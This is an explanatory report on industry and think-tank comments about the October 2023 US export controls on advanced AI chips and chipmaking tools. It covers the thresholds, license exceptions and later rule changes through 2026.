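# Public comments on the October 2023 US export rules for AI chips and chipmaking tools

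## What the October 2023 rules changed and what BIS asked the public

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released two rules that made it harder for China to obtain advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. One rule covers advanced computing chips and supercomputers (the "chip rule"), and the other covers semiconductor manufacturing items (the "tools rule"). Both were interim final rules, meaning that they took legal effect before BIS had considered public comments on them. BIS accepted written comments until January 17, 2024. Chip companies, toolmakers, cloud firms, trade associations and researchers sent them, and much of their argument concerned particular thresholds and definitions.

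### The October 2022 controls and why BIS revised them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed license requirements on certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and items bound for supercomputers in China. It also restricted chipmaking tools and some of what Americans could do to support advanced chip production there. The 2022 control covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lawfully built versions for China that stayed under the limit on data exchange speed. These versions were the A800 and H800. Fortune (2023) described the October 2023 update as closing the loophole that had let companies sell them.

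The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in the chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also wanted to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining many small ones. Press reports had also identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries or used them in datacenters outside China.

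### Which chips the rule covers

The chip rule dropped the interconnect test. It sorts chips by computing power, how densely that power is packed, and whether they are meant for datacenters.

Computing power is measured as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice TPP is the headline figure on a chip's datasheet multiplied by the bit length. A TPP of 4800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. Datasheets often advertise a doubled figure for "sparse" calculations, which skip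 zeros, but BIS uses the ordinary "dense" figure.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable area in square millimetres. That area includes logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with non-planar transistors, which according to CSET usually means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. It excludes memory stacked beside the logic.

The entry for advanced AI chips on the US control list, 3A090, combines the two measures:

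| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A note to the entry then exempts every chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4800. CSET expects BIS and company lawyers to judge whether a chip is meant for datacenters by its features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and by how the designer advertises it. CSET guesses that officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1600 to catch weaker datacenter chips, but that this alone would have covered gaming cards and discontinued products that nobody meant to control. The density and datacenter conditions exclude those products. Exporters can't avoid the controls by putting several weak chips on one circuit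 board, because the thresholds apply to the board's combined figures.

The worked examples below show how these parts apply together. Their figures come from Nvidia's description of its Ada chip family, except the L4's die area, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace and GeForce RTX 40-Series*.

| Chip | Sold for | Dense 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Position under the chip rule |
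|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | gaming | 660.6 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, lighter route available |
| RTX 4080 (16 GB) | gaming | 389.9 | 3,119 | 378.6 | 8.2 | outside 3A090 |
| L40 | datacenters | 362 | 2,896 | 608.5 | 4.8 | 3A090.b, lighter route available |
| L4 | datacenters | 242 | 1,936 | 294.5 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, full license |

The RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, has a TPP of 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. This is over 4,800, so the exemption for non-datacenter chips does not apply. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* reports that Nvidia named the card among the affected products in a securities filing.

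The L4 is a small card that draws 72 watts. Its TPP is 242 × 8, or 1,936, which is less than half of 4800. But its density is 1,936 ÷ 294.5, or about 6.6, which appears to put it in 3A090.a with Nvidia's most powerful datacenter chips. The filing did not name the L4, though Nvidia said its list was not exhaustive. The L40 has 50 percent more computing power than the L4 but falls under the less restrictive 3A090.b, because its die is twice the size. The RTX 4080 exceeds the L4 on both measures but is not covered by either, because Nvidia sells it to gamers. On these numbers, Nvidia would have to cut the L4's performance by about 10 percent to move it into 3A090.b, and by a little over 17 percent to take it out of the entry. One of the points chip companies pressed was whether a chip like the L4 should be controlled at all.

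### Where the controls apply

The 2022 controls covered China and, from January 2023, Macau. The chip rule extended them to countries in three BIS country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). It left out any country also in the friendly groups A:5 or A:6, which exempted Israel and Cyprus. By CSET's count, the rule added 43 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Most of the 43 are in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia.

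BIS said it extended the controls to guard against diversion, the resale or rerouting of chips to China through third countries. For the same reason, it presumes denial of license applications to ship to Macau or a D:5 country. It presumes approval for the other listed countries, unless the buyer is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS also issued a temporary general license, valid through the end of 2025, that let companies from elsewhere keep assembling, testing and distributing chips in the newly covered countries if the chips were meant for use outside those countries.

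Under the headquarters test, an exporter needs a license to send a covered chip anywhere, including Germany or Japan, if it knows that the chip is destined for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wanted to keep Chinese companies from setting up server farms abroad and training AI models there. CSET calls this the first time BIS had used a buyer's headquarters to address circumvention. In CSET's examples, which use Nvidia's H100, a top datacenter chip, BIS would probably refuse a license for an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia and grant one for a subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud there. It would decide an application for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case. Because the test covers only the acquisition of chips, it does not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips that a foreign cloud firm owns. BIS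 asked the public about that separately.

### License Exception NAC

BIS created License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) for the less sensitive cases. This is the "lighter route" in the table above. It is open to datacenter chips in 3A090.b and to non-datacenter chips with a TPP of 4800 or more. A company shipping these chips to Macau or to China or any other Group D:5 country needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under it. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notification, after which BIS tells the company through its online system whether it may use the exception. Shipments to D:1 and D:4 destinations other than Macau need no notification unless the destination is also in D:5. Companies may not use NAC to supply a military end user.

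Although NAC is called a license exception, the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) judged that its notification requirement amounts to a simplified license application, and CSET calls NAC an expedited license whose standard of review is unknown. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year and only 200 additional license applications, so it evidently thought most of the new paperwork would come through NAC.

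### The tools rule in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) expanded the list of controlled chipmaking equipment in the tools rule and moved it from a special entry, 3B090, into the older entries 3B001 and 3B002. BIS expected that using familiar entries would make compliance and enforcement easier worldwide. The license requirement now covers Macau and every country in Group D:5.

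BIS set the *de minimis* level at zero for one class of lithography machine. A foreign-made product normally falls outside US jurisdiction if its share of controlled American content is small enough, but at zero percent, any such content brings the machine under US rules. BIS also rewrote the US-person control, which restricts what American citizens, residents and companies may do to support advanced chip production in China. The change was meant to interfere less with Americans who work for companies from the United States and close allies. A second temporary license gave toolmakers time to find suppliers outside the embargoed countries. Commenters on the 2022 rule had complained that the United States was acting alone, and BIS replied that it was imposing the equipment controls ahead of an agreement it expected among the countries that coordinate export controls.

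### How the comment process worked

US agencies usually publish a proposed rule and collect comments before issuing a final one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from that process. In the chip rule, BIS defended its use of the exemption to people who had commented on the 2022 rule, writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

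Most of both rules took effect on November 17, 2023. But on October 23, the government told Nvidia that the license requirements applied immediately to its datacenter products with a TPP of 4800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

Comments were originally due on December 18, 2023. In mid-December, BIS extended the deadline to January 17, 2024. It explained in its Federal Register notice, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, that it wanted to give commenters more time to review the rules and benefit from the briefings it was giving on them. By the new deadline, the controls had been in force for two months, so companies could write about effects they had already seen.

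Comments on the chip rule went into docket BIS-2022-0025 on regulations.gov, and comments on the tools rule went into docket BIS-2023-0016. A company could keep trade secrets out of public view by filing two versions of its comment. The confidential version needed a file name beginning with "BC" and a statement of the legal grounds for withholding it, and the public version needed a file name beginning with "P". BIS treated any file without either prefix as public. The public dockets may therefore hold less than BIS received, particularly on sales and costs, which companies have the most reason to withhold.

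In February 2024, the Federal Register listed 41 comments on BIS's chip rule and 23 on its tools rule. These figures count filings rather than organizations. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed separate comments on the two rules on the same day, *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) and *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024). The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies doing business with China, covered both rules in one document, *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The extension notice has a separate count of 14 comments, some of which may duplicate the others. The chip rule shares its docket with the October 2022 rule, which drew 49 comments, so a total for the whole docket would include comments from both rounds.

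### The seven questions

BIS welcomed comments on any part of the rules. In the tools rule it encouraged evidence on whether foreign companies had begun to offer equivalents of the controlled equipment since 2022. Section D of the chip rule put seven numbered questions to the public:

1. What further rules should govern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power over the internet, when customers use it to develop large AI models that could be dangerous? BIS asked cloud providers how they would recognize such a customer, whether they could comply with new requirements, and how to keep the disruption to their business small.

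2. Could chips carry built-in limits that make them useless for training the largest models, and so earn an exemption from the controls? BIS sketched one design. A set of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves but could communicate with anything outside the set at no more than 1 gigabyte per second, in at least one direction. Each device would prove its membership with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in tamperproof hardware. BIS wanted specific proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with their cost, their timeline and the likely demand.

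3. How can chip factories recognize an order that US law covers? Some foreign-made chips are "direct products", which fall under US jurisdiction because of the American technology or software behind them, but a factory cannot easily read a chip's TPP from a customer's design files. The chip rule supplied a warning sign: a customer with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS asked for refinements or alternatives that a factory could readily check.

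4. What would happen if companies needed licenses for deemed exports? A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, and the chip rule kept an existing exemption for it. BIS asked how companies protect their technology, and how much American leadership depends on foreign employees.

5. How could BIS narrow the 3A090 thresholds so that they cover only chips of concern for training large-scale AI systems, and how should it define a chip that is not meant for datacenters? (An earlier passage of the rule refers to this as question 6.)

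6. How should BIS define a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country? BIS wanted to know whether exporters can get the information they need to apply the test, and what other factors would serve its purpose.

7. Does the definition of "supercomputer" risk catching ordinary commercial datacenters as they grow? A separate end-use control, a license requirement triggered by what an item will be used for, applies to supercomputers in Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS asked for criteria that would keep machines supporting foreign government agencies under that control and leave purely commercial ones out.

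## What chip companies asked for, and the case for tighter control

AI chip companies wanted BIS to control fewer chips and simplify the paperwork for the rest. They made most of these requests in answer to questions 2, 3 and 5, on limits built into chips, orders at chip factories, and the 3A090 thresholds. Researchers who commented through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, were more worried about whether BIS could enforce the controls it had.

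Web searches turn up no comment on the chip rule from Nvidia, AMD or Intel, although the 41 filings on the docket may include one. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, the rule appeared to ban Nvidia's A800 and H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 for all Chinese companies, and it cut short AMD's thinking about a Chinese variant of its own AI chips. In a statement attacking a later rule, the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, Nvidia praised the federal government for having refrained from dictating how companies design, market and sell mainstream computers. That statement doesn't show what, if anything, Nvidia told BIS about the 2023 thresholds.

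### The economic case for narrower controls

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, made the fullest case for the companies. In its comment on the chip rule, SIA (2024) argued that chip companies need customers around the world to pay for their heavy spending on research and factories. By SIA's figures, more than 80 percent of US chip sales are overseas, and China accounted for 35 percent in 2022. If an American company loses those customers to a foreign rival, it has less to spend on its next generation of chips and the rival has more. SIA pointed out that the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, had acknowledged in December 2023 that export controls may reduce the money available for research.

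The association also thought the controls were driving away customers they did not cover. SIA said many foreign customers were already "designing out" American content because they could not fully understand the existing rules or know what might follow. Even if a manufacturer in a third country needs no license for its product today, it can buy parts elsewhere to keep the product out of reach of US rules.

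SIA gave another reason not to control weaker chips. If controls cover only the most advanced products, a Chinese competitor must spend enormous sums to pursue a small, constantly changing market. Extending the controls to ordinary products removes American suppliers from a much larger market, giving the competitor revenue it can use to catch up. On this reasoning, a lower threshold could speed up the development that BIS wanted to slow.

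The mechanism is plausible, but the filing's figures describe the whole chip industry, and 3A090 covers a small part of it, so they do not show how much research money the chip rule cost anyone. In a follow-up filing that April, SIA (2024) cited better evidence, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of companies affected by US export controls. In that study, American suppliers struggled to replace lost customers, while the affected Chinese firms formed new ties with Chinese suppliers and bought more from non-American ones. SIA also listed Chinese procurement targets, such as Guangdong province's aim that 70 percent of new facilities and services use domestic computing power by the end of 2025. These targets are harder to blame on the controls, because one of SIA's footnotes cites a 2019 report that Beijing had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology, three years before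 the first chip controls.

The US-China Business Council's joint comment on both rules is dated January 17, 2023, although the rules were not issued until that October. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of the council's member companies reported losing sales because customers doubted that supply would continue amid US-China tensions. The council acknowledged that export controls were not the only cause, but it said some technology companies had lost sales because customers expected controls that BIS never imposed. This supports SIA's point about uncertainty.

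### Telling datacenter chips from consumer chips

In answer to question 5, on narrowing 3A090, SIA proposed a mass-market exclusion modeled on an existing one for software. A chip would qualify if shops sold it from stock to anyone, whether over the counter, by mail, online or by telephone, and if buyers could install it without substantial help from the supplier. SIA argued that the government cannot effectively control goods sold this way. The exclusion would probably exempt Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card.

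CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), whose authors wrote in their own names, calls the problem of separating datacenter chips from consumer chips "to some extent intractable". It explains that developers need only tens to hundreds of controlled chips to train a leading model for a single application, such as generating code, predicting protein sequences or navigating a robot. Developers can also train such models fairly cheaply on gaming cards. Whether a chip is sold for gaming or for datacenters therefore reveals little about what a buyer could do with it. But the fact that gaming cards can train these smaller models also gives SIA some support, since tighter limits on datacenter chips would not keep the models out of reach.

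SIA also asked BIS to define "datacenter" as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through complex computing, network and storage infrastructure. It wanted to separate large sites where many customers train models from "edge" equipment, which runs finished models closer to their users. SIA's first definition had no minimum size, so it could have covered an office server room. Its April filing added a minimum computing capability, to be set by BIS. The US-China Business Council wanted BIS to name the applications or datacenters it was worried about and to tie the definition to the processor's specifications. That would fit the rule better, because BIS must decide what a chip is for, and describing the building does not settle that when the same chip works in both datacenters and edge equipment.

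BIS preferred to let manufacturers judge whether a chip was for datacenters. Kendler, a BIS official, said in remarks published as WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules* that a manufacturer would generally know whether it had designed or marketed a chip for that use. She added that technical characteristics could make a chip a datacenter chip however it was marketed, and that companies in doubt could ask BIS to classify their chips.

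This was little help to companies that resell other firms' chips. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents more than 400 companies, addressed their problem in its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024). SIIA proposed that BIS split 3A090.a.1, the paragraph for chips with a TPP of 4800 or more, into one entry for datacenter chips and another for all other chips. The manufacturer would pass the right code down the supply chain, and a reseller's software could determine from the code whether the chip needed a full license or could use License Exception NAC.

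SIIA proposed no change to 3A090.a.2, the high-density paragraph. It did not need to split that paragraph, which already covers only datacenter chips. Non-datacenter chips below 4800 are exempt from 3A090, and any chip at 4800 or above falls under a.1. The proposal would not have loosened the controls. It also would have required no new judgments, since manufacturers already have to determine whether a chip is a datacenter chip.

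The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not take up these proposals in its April 2024 corrections rule. Instead, it told exporters using License Exception NAC to submit a data sheet or similar document showing the chip's intended purpose and how the company marketed it, which would let the agency decide chip by chip. At the end of April, SIA listed both the datacenter definition and the mass-market exclusion among its unanswered requests.

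### Making NAC a true license exception

The US-China Business Council called NAC "a slimmed-down license". SIA complained that BIS had published the rule before building the filing system or settling how agencies would review notifications.

SIA's boldest request on NAC was to open it to datacenter chips with a TPP below 4800, regardless of their performance density. This would have helped small, dense chips like Nvidia's L4. SIA argued that BIS already treats chips below 4800 as less powerful, since it exempts those not meant for datacenters. SIA saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" why high density should rule out NAC.

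BIS had explained, however, that it wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Three L4s have a combined TPP of 5,808, more than the RTX 4090's. The exemption SIA relied on covers only chips that are not designed or marketed for datacenters, where buyers are most likely to combine chips. SIA could have argued that linking many small chips wastes too much performance to be worthwhile, but its filing does not. BIS did not change its position, and its *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, as updated in November 2024, still excludes every datacenter chip in 3A090.a.

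The industry had more success with its procedural questions. The table compares SIA's main requests on NAC with the April 2024 rule. The US-China Business Council made several of the same requests.

| Request | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| Explain when one notification covers several exports | Allowed one notification for repeat shipments of the same items to the same end user, up to a stated value and quantity |
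| Explain what quantity to enter when a customer has ordered only samples | Allowed estimates of future sales, without saying what period they should cover |
| Accept a contract or letter of intent in place of a purchase order | Kept the purchase order requirement, except for commercial samples |
| Drop notification for deals involving a Chinese-headquartered company when the goods end up outside China | Required notification for exports to such companies wherever they are |
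| Review a product and its end users once, then accept annual reports | No change |
| Give bulk authorizations and take reports after shipment | No change |
| Publish a formal interagency review process with appeals | Clarified the 25-day timetable but added no appeal |

The same rule split NAC in two. NAC still requires notification and now covers only exports to Macau, to China and other Group D:5 countries, and to companies headquartered in any of them. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers exports to the other listed countries and transfers within a single country, and requires no notification. The change was mostly a new name for shipments that had never needed notification. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said its online system would give exporters an answer on the 25th day if officials had not contacted them sooner. The 25-day count pauses during a funding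 lapse, a catastrophe or a system failure lasting several days.

Few companies used NAC. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had received 66 notifications since October 2023. BIS had expected 3,000 in a single year, so this was about 2 percent of the forecast. GAO did not explain the shortfall or report how many of the 66 succeeded. The count understates the trade involved because one notification can cover many shipments. BIS and an industry association told GAO that some companies had redesigned their chips to stay below the thresholds. Others may have decided that applying wasn't worth the effort. SIA had warned that repetitive reviews would inundate BIS, but that did not happen.

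The US-China Business Council raised two problems specific to consumer goods. BIS guidance said a distributor could not be a party to a NAC notification, and the council could not tell whether this barred all sales through distributors or only meant that exporters need not name them. It also wanted an exception for repairing products, such as videogame consoles, sold before the rule took effect, because Chinese law requires sellers to supply replacement parts for up to two years. Customers would return the defective part for destruction, so no extra chip would stay in China. The council did not name a console that needed the exception. Any console chip with a TPP below 4800 would already be exempt, and even the RTX 4080 is well below that.

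### Helping foundries recognize controlled orders

Question 3 concerned foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. SIA found the chip rule's "red flag", or warning sign, helpful but preferred a published list of entities. Companies already check the parties to a sale against several BIS lists and could quickly add another to their software.

A list is easier to apply, but it catches only customers that BIS has already identified, so a newly created front company would pass. The red flag at least directs attention to the product's transistor count and memory, although it too depends on knowing where the customer is headquartered.

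SIA had wanted to know which customers to refuse. In January 2025, BIS instead issued an interim final rule on due diligence that set up lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are datacenter chips under 3A090.a, but companies on the lists qualify for different treatment. Foundries can more readily trust these companies, while unfamiliar customers have more to prove. This closes much of the gap that a front company could use, but it makes more work for legitimate newcomers. In February, BIS (2025) had to correct a drafting problem in the license requirement that it had added to 3A090 less than four weeks earlier.

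### Limits inside chips, and inspections outside them

SIA answered question 2, on limits built into chips, by warning about "on-chip governance" in general. It said foreign buyers might avoid American chips with such features because they worried about privacy or feared that the US government could monitor how they used the chips. SIA also doubted that anyone could track semiconductors this way when the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

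The first point is serious, because a buyer may distrust a locked-down chip even if the lock only limits its connections. The second is weaker, because the design BIS had sketched only slows a group of chips' connections to the outside, which requires no tracking. The trillion chips also include the simple ones in cars and household appliances, which no one proposed to lock. BIS had asked whether its design would work and what it would cost, but SIA did not answer either question.

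CNAS recommended a registry of controlled AI chips combined with random inspections, neither of which depended on a new chip design. It also recommended that BIS draw up new country groups based on the risk that chips sent to a country would end up in China. CNAS had estimated that, without major changes in enforcement, buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025. Training a leading general-purpose model takes a similar number, so one year's smuggling at the top of that range could supply enough chips for one. If a specialized model needs 100 chips, 10,000 would be enough for 100 such models.

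CNAS asked BIS for an explicit strategy because the chip rule cites military planning, surveillance, weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and the AI systems behind these uses need very different amounts of hardware. A control that slows the training of a very large model may not affect target recognition. CNAS wanted the controls on chipmaking equipment, chips, supercomputers, cloud computing and AI models to serve the same stated goals. SIA also wanted controls tailored to specific national security objectives, but expected this to produce narrower controls. The proposed registry would also have imposed new duties on exporters or owners, while SIA was asking for fewer reports. The April 2024 rule included neither the registry nor the proposed random inspections.

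### What companies still found unclear

SIA and the US-China Business Council complained that companies could not tell what the rules required. SIA's example was the temporary general license for assembly and testing in the newly covered countries, which it read as applying only to recipients located in Macau or a D:5 country. SIA thought this limit was accidental and asked BIS to confirm that it was, then asked again in April.

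SIA also wanted BIS to treat competitors fairly by fast-tracking products comparable to those it had already licensed for a rival, and by publishing a register of licenses by product type. Without a register, companies had to rely on rumors and market research to learn what BIS would approve.

GAO found similar complaints when it analyzed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules and interviewed four companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer. It sorted the problems into ten categories, including clarity, complexity, cost and lost business. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. GAO recorded what companies reported and did not assess whether the rules achieved their aims. It credited BIS with clarifying provisions, answering common questions online and creating new exceptions. In October 2024,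 nine months after the comment period closed, BIS was still reviewing unanswered comments.

By mid-2025, companies were also confused about which rules applied. BIS had announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, but some companies heard they could still use its license exceptions. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that some SIA members were unsure whether the 2022 and 2023 chip rules were still in force.

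### The January 2026 change for H200-class chips

In January 2026, BIS loosened its policy on chip sales to China further than SIA had asked in 2024. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China or Macau of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exporters must also meet other conditions. SIA had asked for easier treatment of datacenter chips with a TPP below 4,800, less than a quarter of the new limit.

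Exporters still need a license, whereas SIA wanted a notification process for weaker chips. But the dispute over density matters less now, because a chip like the L4, which had faced a presumption of denial because of its density, can qualify for case-by-case review based on its TPP and memory bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. That is close to SIA's claim that a strong chip industry is itself a security asset, but the similarity does not show that the comments persuaded anyone. In 2023, BIS had emphasized denying China technology for military modernization. Selling H200s to Chinese companies may support American leadership in AI but also help China's military modernize, and a case-by-case policy leaves licensing officers to weigh these effects.

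## What toolmakers asked for: controls that allies share

Chipmaking tools are the machines that print, deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers of a chip. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA compete for Chinese orders with foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The American companies objected to the tools rule mainly because it stopped them from doing work their foreign rivals could still legally do.

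Web searches found no comment on the tools rule from any of these five companies, from a Korean company, or from SEMI, a trade association with more than 3,000 members across the chip supply chain, though the docket may include some. The fullest available case for controls that allies share is the Semiconductor Industry Association's comment on the tools rule (2024).

### Where American and allied controls differ

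The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed on a list of machines that need a license for export to China. SIA objected to American restrictions on anything outside that list, but not to the list itself.

Two of these restrictions are end-use controls in section 744.23 of the US export regulations. The first covers items for use in a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, which the tools rule defines as logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below or with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND memory with at least 128 layers. The second covers items on the US control list that will help develop or build chipmaking tools in China. Section 744.6 adds the US-person control, which restricts American companies from shipping or servicing even foreign-made machines that US law does not otherwise cover.

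The table shows the position in January 2024, as SIA described it.

| Activity in China | American company | Dutch or Japanese company |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a machine on the agreed list | Needs a license | Needs a license |
| Selling an unlisted machine to an advanced chip factory | Needs a license | Free to sell |
| Servicing an unlisted machine in an advanced chip factory | Needs a license | Free to service |
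| Supplying parts on the US control list to a Chinese toolmaker | Needs a license | Free to supply, unless its own government lists the part |

Dutch and Japanese law lets officials require a license for an unlisted item in particular cases. But the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) said only the United States prohibited its companies from supporting advanced chip production in China. SIA named Korea, Taiwan and Israel as other places whose toolmakers could take over that work.

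The October 2023 change to the US-person control helped individual Americans more than American toolmakers. An American engineer at a Japanese company could now service its foreign-made machines in an advanced Chinese factory, while an American company still needed a license to do the same job.

### The five-part remedy and its legal basis

SIA asked BIS to persuade allies to adopt the same item list, license exceptions, licensing policy, and end-user and end-use controls. It also wanted a "no undercut" rule, under which one country would not license a sale that another had refused.

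SIA argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required BIS to pursue controls that allies share. The Act says that unilateral controls on goods widely available abroad are generally less effective. It directs the President to seek other governments' cooperation in imposing consistent controls, "to the extent possible", and requires continuing evaluation so that controls do not damage American technological leadership. The passages SIA cited oblige the government to seek agreement but do not forbid it to act first, and BIS read the Act the same way.

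SEMI's public statements take a position similar to the one in SIA's filing. In February, Freifeld (2023) reported in *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China may not be tough enough* that SEMI had warned that American controls would not be effective unless allies adopted comparable ones. In a statement on the day BIS released the October rules, SEMI (2023) cited "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to report their effects to the government, but it proposed no remedy.

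Korean companies had reason to be wary of SIA's plan, because it would subject their own sales to export controls. Asia Business Daily's *US Equipment Industry Demands Equal Regulation for Allies* reported one interpretation in Korea, that SIA's real target was Japan, America's main competitor in tools. Samsung and SK Hynix also had authorizations to protect. BIS had extended these in October 2023, letting the two Korean chipmakers keep supplying certain controlled equipment to their factories in China.

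### Were Chinese toolmakers already gaining?

SIA cited a Reuters report that local manufacturers won 47.25 percent of Chinese foundries' machinery tenders from January to August 2023, and it blamed American limits on servicing. If a Chinese factory making older chips cannot get its Western machines serviced, it replaces them with Chinese ones, which the United States and its allies cannot oversee.

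The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The eight months ended before BIS issued the tools rule, so the figure can only reflect earlier controls and China's own policies. SIA gave no share for previous years, and a share of tenders may differ from a share of spending. BIS had also exempted some servicing at factories that make no advanced chips. But BIS told commenters that exporters need a license for many kinds of equipment and materials if they do not know whether a Chinese factory makes advanced chips. That could easily deter a supplier from serving an older factory.

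By December 2023, the industry was also warning of a sharp rise in Chinese domestic orders for chips and tools after the latest controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at 'All Time High,' Chip Industry Official Says* (2023). SIA added that Huawei was selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip. The phone shows that China was advancing despite the controls, but supporters of much tighter controls could cite it too.

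### Why BIS acted before its allies

In the preamble to the tools rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military programs, and that the threat was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. Kendler, the BIS official, made the same argument that November. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls, Official Says* (2023), she also acknowledged that coordinated controls reduce "backfill", meaning sales by foreign suppliers who replace American ones.

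The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why the United States acted before its allies in 2022. One is the danger of stockpiling, which BIS had also cited. The other is that Washington wanted to show allies it would bear costs itself before asking them to. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain Sight* adds that the 2022 rule named 11 types of equipment for which American technology had no foreign substitute.

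The US strategy of going first worked for listed machines. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. But allies had not adopted matching end-use controls by the time SIA filed its comments. The danger of stockpiling helps explain why BIS moved quickly in 2022, but it is a weaker explanation for why those controls were still missing 15 months later.

Some companies also disputed that the listed tools had no substitutes, telling BIS that several of the 2022 entries covered machines available outside the United States and used for older chips. BIS dropped one entry, on equipment for depositing thin cobalt layers, after a commenter explained that factories used such machines for 65-nanometre chips. It also narrowed an entry on tungsten. Evidently, an entry aimed at an irreplaceable machine can be worded in a way that also covers ordinary ones.

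BIS would not drop the control on toolmaking in China. It reasoned that if Chinese companies could build their own tools, the controls on advanced chip factories would become obsolete. But it narrowed the toolmaking control, which in 2022 had applied even to screws and tubing, to items on the US control list.

One commenter on the 2022 rule wanted much stricter controls, fearing that Chinese foundries would resell their machines to companies making military products. BIS replied that toolmakers usually have staff on site. This reply partly supports SIA's complaint about servicing, since American staff cannot monitor machines they are not allowed to service.

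### Licenses that arrive too late

BIS had tried to reduce the disadvantage to American companies. Under the tools rule, it presumes approval of a license required by the end-use controls if a foreign-made item outside US jurisdiction performs the same function. It also presumes approval for factories in China that belong to companies from the United States or close allies.

SIA appreciated the attempt but thought it would fail. An American company must still apply for a license when its competitor doesn't have to, which gives customers a reason to buy from the competitor. SIA said many companies had waited years for licenses and that the industry had to prepare thousands of applications. BIS had told an earlier commenter that companies can apply before they have an order and that a license generally lasts four years. Both provisions help with predictable sales, but not if the licensing decision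 takes years.

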